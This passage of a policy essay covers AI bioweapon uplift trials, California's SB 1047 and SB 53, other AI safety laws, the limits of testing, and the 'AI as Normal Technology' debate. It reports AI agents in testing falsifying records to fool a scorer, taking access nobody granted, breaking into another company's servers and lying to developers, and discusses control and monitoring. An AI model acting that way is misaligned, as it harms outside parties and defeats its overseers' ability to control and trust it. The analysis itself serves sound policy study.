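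All these ratings are self-assessments. A company avoids the cost of stronger safeguards if it rates its model below a threshold, though a rating above the threshold may earn it a reputation for both power and responsibility. Outsiders can read the published reasoning but can seldom repeat the tests. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 finding for the later Mythos 5.1, noted that the finding depended heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations, and asked for third-party evaluations. As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported any uplift trial with people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In that trial, groups of eight to ten spent up to two days writing a plan.

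### Whether rules should wait for measured uplift

A legislator could require safeguards only after a trial has shown that a model gives dangerous help, or could require them whenever the developer cannot rule out such help. The first option avoids burdening useful products because of a danger that may not exist. For example, a filter that blocks weapon-makers will also sometimes refuse a scientist working on a vaccine.

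Waiting for proof from trials like this one would take a long time. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Effective safeguards also take months to build. If regulators waited for proof before imposing a rule, it would therefore usually apply to models that people had already stopped using. Proof would also require bigger trials. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

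The second option, a rule that applies whenever uplift "cannot be ruled out", would in practice cover every capable model permanently unless it also specified how much uplift is too much. No trial can rule out every possible uplift, because even a much larger one would leave some improvement within the range of plausible effects.

The rule becomes usable once it has a numerical limit. If the limit were a fivefold increase in novices' success, Active Site's results would have been enough to clear the models of mid-2025. If it were a twofold increase, they would not have been enough, because both 2.35 and 2.62 are above two. Choosing the limit is a political judgement about how much extra risk of an outbreak is acceptable. Laws that define a catastrophe by deaths or dollars specify how bad the harm must be, but not how likely a model has to make it.

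Righetti proposes that companies build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, and that researchers run trials about twice a year to check the faster tests done at each release. He accepts some extra risk between trials, provided the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. This approach does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back. There is a good case for requiring proof of safety before such a release and being more flexible about models that stay on a company's own servers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models gives an example of that flexibility. The company released one model in two forms, and the form for general use has additional safeguards that block some work in biology.

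Ideally, someone other than the developer would run the trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so money is not the main obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. But OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, so the lab will have to show that it can publish results its funders dislike.

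Governments can also act without measuring how much AI helps novices. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Checks on such orders can stop a dangerous customer whether the plan came from a chatbot, a textbook or years of training.

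## California's SB 1047 and the safety laws now in force

California's Senate Bill 1047 was one of the first attempts in the United States to make AI developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California and New York have since passed weaker versions of its main ideas, and the European Union has its own rules.

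### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Researchers usually estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

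The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which mainly meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human supervision, if a person who did the same would be committing a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

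SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. A court would therefore have had to consider uplift, which researchers tried to measure in the biology trial.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

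The bill required developers to take reasonable care, but didn't make them liable for every disaster their models caused. A court would have judged that care by considering how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for later violations. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

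A post in the newsletter thezvi responding to the veto describes the bill as mostly requiring a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This understates the bill's audit requirements and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. But developers would not have needed a licence, and each would have made the first assessment of its own model's risk.

### Who supported and opposed the bill

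That August, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a public letter. Yann LeCun, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, opposed it. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

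| Who | Position | Main argument | Does it depend on how capable AI is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio and Russell | For | AI could soon help cause catastrophes, and the bill asks little of developers | Yes, on AI being powerful |
| Gary Marcus | For | Companies are releasing systems that they cannot make reliable | Yes, on AI being limited |
| Wiener | For | Companies' voluntary promises are not enforceable | Only in assuming a serious risk |
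| LeCun | Against | Existential risk from such systems is an illusion, and the bill would damage open models | The first part does |
| Ng | Against | Laws should regulate uses of AI, not the technology | No |
| Li | Against | The bill would harm innovation, universities and open models | No |
| OpenAI | Against | The federal government should set the rules | No |

Among these opponents, only LeCun relied on the limits of AI, and he also had an argument that didn't depend on them. Marcus thinks LLMs are unreliable and unlikely to lead to general intelligence, yet he supported the bill. His position is consistent, because an unreliable system can do serious damage if someone connects it to the wrong machinery, and a criminal needs only a few good answers from it.

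Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that the law should regulate the bomb and leave motor manufacturers alone. Regulating uses in this way works well for hospitals and banks, which regulators can find and inspect, but less well for misuse, because people planning attacks don't seek approval. It also would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

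Fortune (2024) reports Li's view that the bill was well intended but would harm American innovation, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would deter people from building on open models, which anyone can download. The final text required a shutdown only for copies that the developer controlled, not those that others had downloaded. However, it also required developers to consider what others might do with a modified copy before releasing the original. A company like Meta might reasonably have stopped releasing its largest models, which would have hurt university researchers who relied on them, even though the bill placed no duties on those researchers. That is a real drawback, but a company can't recall an open model if it turns out to be dangerous.

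Senator Wiener replied to the industry that it had already acknowledged the danger. In a statement from his office after the veto, he praised the large laboratories' promises to monitor risks but said that "voluntary commitments from industry are not enforceable".

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose what to regulate. He did not argue that AI was too limited to be dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security.

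He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk environment, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

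The point about small models is correct, but it supports adding rules for them, not exempting large ones. The bill also required a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a model that drafts emails may also be able to write software for a cyberattack, and its developer does not know which a future customer will want. The bill's safety duties concerned the possibility of critical harm, so they would not have required a safety check for each email.

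A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempts lower-revenue companies from most of its duties. His objection about small models therefore applies at least as strongly to SB 53.

### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to propose a new framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Wiener then wrote SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as imposing disclosure and transparency duties. New York followed with its RAISE Act. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market.

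| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | More than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Never |
| SB 53, California | More than 10²⁶ operations, and for most duties revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
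| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, European Union | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

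The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

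None of these laws requires anyone to determine whether a model understands anything. An official can check a company's revenue in its accounts and estimate its computation from records of the chips it used, but there is no comparable record for understanding. A developer could also dispute any finding by using a different definition of understanding.

Developers can also estimate computation before they start training. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, considering whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Computation does well on both criteria. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will have effects well beyond the state.

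Computation is a much less accurate measure of danger. It leaves out the tools around a model, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. A threshold is best used to decide which models deserve a closer look, as the EU does. There, a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing one.

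SB 53's revenue threshold exempts universities and small companies from its heavier duties, but it also exempts a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few sales. Such a start-up would still have to report incidents, but it would face no fine under the law for failing to do so, because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under the EU rules, a company with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined €600 million, or 3%.

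### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Every law in the table calls for developers to assess their models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that these assessments cannot give lawmakers the assurance they want, because nobody has a causal theory that connects a model's test results to its later behaviour.

They compare AI with cars. The force on a car in a crash is

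F = m × a,

where m is its mass and a is how sharply it slows down. If a car protects its passengers at 50 km/h, it should protect them at 30 km/h, because the car slows less sharply and the force is smaller. One test therefore says something about many crashes that nobody staged. Drug trials work similarly when doctors scale a dose to a patient's weight. No such rule connects a neural network's answer to one question with its answer to the next.

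Their example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. Testers try six requests. The three dangerous ones all contain the word "help", as in "Can you help me build a bomb?", and the three safe ones don't. A toy that refuses whenever it hears "help" gets a perfect score but still answers a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

The example is even better than they claim, because the word "bomb", like "help", appears in all three dangerous requests and in none of the safe ones. A perfect score is consistent with at least three rules: refuse requests containing "help", refuse requests containing "bomb", or refuse dangerous requests. More varied questions would rule out the first two, but there would always be other shortcuts the testers had not thought of. BERT's success with the word "not" was a real case of such a shortcut.

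Stanovsky and colleagues go too far, however, in claiming that no benchmark of any size can indicate future behaviour. Suppose testers draw n requests at random from those that customers actually make, and the model handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

so 3,000 requests without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Nobody needs a theory of the model for this, just as a pollster doesn't need a theory of the brain to estimate an election result.

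The calculation works only if later requests resemble the sample and the developer has not tuned the model to the test. Stanovsky and colleagues rightly warn that developers often tune models this way. Attackers deliberately break the first condition by searching for unusual requests that get past the safeguards. Testing for very rare disasters is also impractical, because showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion requests would take about three billion tests. The objection is therefore weak for a chatbot that answers questions about train times but strong for catastrophic risk, which all four laws address.

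Developers who assess catastrophic risk mostly use tests to look for dangerous abilities. If a model breaks into a test server, we don't need a causal theory to conclude that it can break into that kind of server. A failed attempt proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with better tools. Failure is therefore a poor reason to leave safeguards out, though success can justify adding them. OpenAI and Anthropic applied this reasoning when they strengthened protections for models that they could not rule out would help someone develop biological weapons.

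Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating AI according to how it is used. A person would have to supervise every AI decision where a malfunction would be grave, as in medical devices or border control, however well the system had scored on tests. Warning labels would be enough for games or spam filters. This is close to what Ng and Newsom wanted, and it is well suited to harms caused by unreliable systems, although Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a tired supervisor may become a "rubber stamp". It does little about misuse, because the person in charge of the system is the one misusing it.

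### Learning from incidents

Besides requiring tests before release, a law can require companies to report what goes wrong, which requires no prediction. Aviation became safer largely in this way. The break-in at Hugging Face was an obvious chance to test SB 53's reporting rule, but California officials said the incident did not meet the rule's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

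This is because of how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Stealing or tampering with a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, and the same is true of losing control of a model. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some agents falsified records in July, but they were trying to fool an imaginary scorer, which is hard to classify as a control.

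SB 1047's wider definition counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If the models were large enough, the break-in would probably have qualified. A report would still have come too late to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended. An earlier report about the agents that exchanged notes in May might have helped more, but probably no one would have thought those notes increased the risk of critical harm.

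Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, now wants a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would cover a repeat of the July accident, but it is so closely fitted to that accident that it might miss a different one.

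SB 53's incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state must publish an anonymised summary of them each year, starting in 2027.

### Checking whether companies keep their promises

An auditor's job is to compare what a company does with what it promised to do, which doesn't require predicting a model's behaviour either. An auditor at OpenAI in early July could have found, without any theory of deep learning, that nobody was running the monitoring software on the cyber tests and that staff had let a test continue after a security alert.

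SB 53 does not require such audits. A draft described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required them from 2030, to give a very young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law only makes large developers explain how they use outside assessors. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener predicts that audits could return under the next governor. SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the state certify AI systems, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. Companies would have had a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier.

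Audits against a company's own promises also depend on what it promises, since a company could fully comply with a framework that requires very little. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework but lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows that a small change can matter a lot.

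### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Courts can act after harm occurs, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. Stanovsky and colleagues think relying on liability alone would mean learning through serious harm. They cite thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before regulators tightened their rules. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A pandemic that killed a million people would bankrupt any developer before it could compensate all the families.

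The first big test began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta dismissed stories of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. His explanation resembles LeCun's, but he draws the opposite conclusion about regulation.

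The suit relies on much older laws than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by allegedly misleading the public about safety and letting agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

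OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Agents from other laboratories, including Anthropic, have also broken into outside systems. That may be a reason to sue those laboratories too, but it does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

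The state seeks $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, but it might count violations differently. The more important demands are that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and SB 53 seems to have led to no public penalty by December 2026.

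Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that a win for the state would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to take reasonable precautions of this kind before training began. A court order would bind only OpenAI, and would come only after its agents had broken into another company.

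## The proposal to treat AI as a normal technology

California's safety laws and its lawsuit put pressure on the companies that build AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want lawmakers to pay more attention to how people use AI and to how well society could withstand an accident or attack. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

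"AI as Normal Technology" counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. It argues that AI will probably change society over decades, as those did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

### Why better models change society slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of technological change. Invention produces new methods such as LLMs, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion occurs as people and organisations change their habits to use the products. Invention can be very fast, but the later stages take longer because people have to learn, organisations have to reorganise, and mistakes can have serious consequences.

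"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This helps identify sepsis in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it. But on the ward, the prescription comes only after the doctor has spotted the problem, too late for a prediction to help. A hospital that has been through this will test the next tool slowly, however capable it is.

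Outside medicine, too, useful changes can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but took more than 20 years because they had to practise on real roads without killing people.

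Many people can adopt a product without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study that reported this estimated that generative AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it (0.125/0.5 = 0.25). The figures are out of date, but it still matters whether people rely on a tool or have only tried it.

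Unreliability also slows diffusion. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. For example, if two agents each book the right flight 90% of the time, a travel company could much more safely use one that always fails on the same kind of trip than one that fails at random.

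### Why the argument does not depend on AI being limited

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

On this view, AI leads to a loss of control in two steps. Greater capability gives a system more power, and the system then uses that power against people's wishes. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they focus on alignment, or training AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. An operator can give an agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when something unusual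 happens. Stock exchanges adopted similar curbs after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

This view does not depend on the claim that LLMs understand nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that readers who found their view more convincing because GPT-5 was disappointing had probably misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a sudden breakthrough would not count against their view. Someone could believe that LLMs contain good models of the world and can prove new theorems, and still expect hospitals to adopt them slowly.

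The argument does depend on one claim about ability, that AI will rarely be much better than people who are using AI. Chess is an exception, because a human partner can do little except accept the computer's moves, and a person in that position cannot supervise effectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

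The prediction about persuasion is hard to test, because no ethics board would let researchers try to persuade volunteers to do themselves serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that much can be learned from experiments in which participants lose only £20. They also think it rarely matters that people are slower than AI, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked in parallel for days before anyone at the company realised what they were doing.

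### Resilience instead of restriction

Requests to a model often don't reveal their purpose, which makes misuse hard to prevent at the model itself. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask a model to collect public information about the person and write a persuasive email. Marketing departments ask for the same things, so a model that refused every such request would be useless to them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the effort into defenses such as email filters and secure browsers, which protect the employee however the message was written. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the stages where an attacker has to buy materials.

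Narayanan and Kapoor would make the companies that build and use AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to be careful. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo reportedly had the most cautious culture and has done best, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They acknowledge that the market has not rewarded caution in the same way in social media. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm a recommendation algorithm does, so the company that runs it risks less by being careless.

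Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its operator didn't intend. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They therefore expect organisations to weed out dangerous systems while the stakes are still low.

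They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for building it, export controls on chips, and bans on open models. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long, because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the limits would create single points of failure. If thousands of businesses relied on the same two or three models, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. The limits would also leave fewer researchers with the access they need to find the flaw.

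Resilience means reducing both the chance that a shock causes harm and the severity of any harm that follows. The authors list many measures that they think would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- more technical experts in government
- transparency from developers of high-stakes systems
- mandatory reports of serious incidents
- legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers
- stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

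SB 53 already contains versions of three of these measures (transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection), so supporters of resilience don't have to oppose every law aimed at frontier developers. They would have more reason to object to a law like SB 1047 if it stopped companies from releasing open models. Their argument also leaves room for laws on existing harms such as deepfakes, as noted in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship.

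But the two approaches conflict over open models and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread powerful AI widely so that defenders have it too, and they admit this would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend spreading it cautiously and being ready to change course. This is reasonable for policies a government can reverse, but a government cannot reverse the release of an open model.

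### How metaphors lead to different laws

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) goes further in rejecting the picture of AI as a mind. It describes large models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. Co-author Cosma Shalizi (2025) explains that culture always passes between minds in some outward form, such as speech or diagrams, and that a cultural technology, such as printing, changes how it passes. In a follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi compare models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. They think it is a "category error" to regard models as self-motivated agents in the making.

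This description fits a chatbot that summarises medical research quite well. It fits poorly when an agent finds a password and logs in to another company's servers, because libraries don't take actions like that. A model can be like a library while an agent built on it is not, because an agent is a trained model with tools attached. The comparison to markets is also only partly reassuring, because markets have no desires but can still crash and ruin people who never took part in them.

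In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that lawmakers' metaphors for AI affect the laws they write. If they think of AI as a tool, they may regulate its uses, as they do with medical devices and cars. If they think of it as an agent that might seek power, they are more likely to limit the computation companies can use for training, or to require evidence that a system will not deceive people.

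Her copyright example shows how much can depend on this. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, defended training on copyrighted books by asking whether he could read textbooks and use what he learned to create new knowledge. The defence sounds natural if a model is like a student, but nobody thinks of a library as reading its books, so if a model is more like a library, the company would have to justify the copying in some other way.

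The language people used about the Hugging Face break-in raised a similar problem. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing that OpenAI's agents formed "civilizations" and for comparing one to Alexander the Great. She argues that such language distracts from the people at OpenAI who ignored warning signs. She is right that the agents' talk of sacrifice is not evidence of emotion. But it is useful to know that they kept looking for ways around obstacles, because an inspector who thought of them only as tools might not test for that.

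Legislators can use different metaphors for AI for different purposes. A dog acts on its own, and courts still hold its owner responsible when it bites someone. Legislators can likewise require tests for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents and make companies liable for what their agents do.

### The exchange with the authors of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario also published in April 2025, describes AI systems speeding up AI research until they become superintelligent within a few years. Its authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander. When they asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, the two said it would be much like 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think later outcomes depend too much on what people decide.

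Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence for this. By their account, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology of 2026 were "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, as he has acknowledged. Their own view makes no predictions about 2035, and no breakthrough is supposed to count against it, so it needs some other way to be proved wrong. They offer a few tests, including how quickly people adopt AI for important tasks. They admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

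Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about AI that improves itself. They reply that many limits on AI's effects lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even self-improving AI would not be an exception to the usual pattern.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the delay comes from AI research. Suppose a new hospital tool needs two years of AI research and 18 years of trials, approvals and staff training. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall only from 20 years to 18.2. Now suppose a new kind of cyberattack needs two years of AI research and one month of preparation. The same speed-up would cut the total from 25 months to 3.4. Self-improvement could therefore leave hospitals almost unchanged while giving the people who protect their computers much less time to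 prepare.

Alexander also doubts that people are close to the limit of forecasting ability. He argues that evolution on the African savanna did not select for forecasting, so it would be surprising if human brains were nearly as good at it as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they are comparing AI with trained teams that use polls and computers, and that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from huge amounts of calculation. This answers the point about evolution, but their claim about calculation is a guess that only forecasting contests can settle.

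They also disagree about deception. Prospect reports that Kokotajlo warns developers are already catching AI systems lying. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happens but regard it as an engineering problem. In their view, developers can look inside a model and use other AI to check its work, and further defences can limit the damage if those checks fail. The two sides have nonetheless worked on a joint statement of the policies they agree on.

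### Fast adoption and agents that do not wait

Critics can accept that technologies usually spread slowly and still reject the conclusion that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not make a technology normal. Its author thinks the policy advice may be right for the opposite reason, that AI is so unusual that Western countries cannot risk slowing their own defences. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and that it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over mental work too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many people would specify and supervise what AI does, which again assumes that they can judge the results.

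Adoption can also speed up suddenly when a company changes its product. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models for almost a year after the first release, but use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. They present this as evidence that habits hold adoption back. It is also evidence that a supplier can sometimes remove that obstacle with one update, at least when customers don't have to change anything.

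Average adoption matters for jobs and productivity, but it is a poor guide to misuse, since one criminal group can start using a new model without waiting for everyone else. Slow diffusion may even favour attackers, because if hospitals and water companies take decades to reorganise around AI, they may also take years to install AI defences. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI sooner. That would help, but it will probably be difficult if AI spreads as slowly as they expect.

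The break-in at Hugging Face challenged the proposal more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that organisations would give a system access to important things only after it had proved reliable. OpenAI's agents were still being tested, and they took access that nobody had given them. The 2025 essay had also predicted that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents were ineffective in that they wasted days on an imaginary scorer, but they were also dangerous, because they broke into another company's servers.

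### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed after the incidents

In September 2026 they responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology, and admitted three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

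They still prefer control, meaning restrictions placed around a system, to alignment. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI failed to use them. A year earlier they had written that control did not "even seem particularly hard", but they now say it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in research, usable tools and better-run organisations. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

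Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents support their expectation that problems will appear gradually, because the agents were bad at hiding, people found out while the harm was still small, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair reading of what happened in July. However, agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the evidence, so the known incidents cannot show that all such agents are bad at hiding. Early warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI had warnings in May and June but let the tests continue. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is still unclear whether companies will now change.

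Their change of view on cyberattacks may matter more for policy. In 2025 they argued that AI's ability to find software flaws tended to favour defenders, so restricting it would be counterproductive unless that changed. They now consider it plausible that more capable agents will end this advantage, and they call for urgent action to help defenders. They do not conclude that governments should restrict the models, but they have less reason than before to rule it out.

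### Deciding on a rule when experts disagree

Suppose a safety rule would cost $2 billion and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion loss by a tenth. If the chance without the rule is p, the expected saving is

0.1 × p × $1 trillion = p × $100 billion.

The saving exceeds the cost when p is greater than 2%. If p were 3%, the rule would reduce the chance to 2.7% and save an expected $3 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion.

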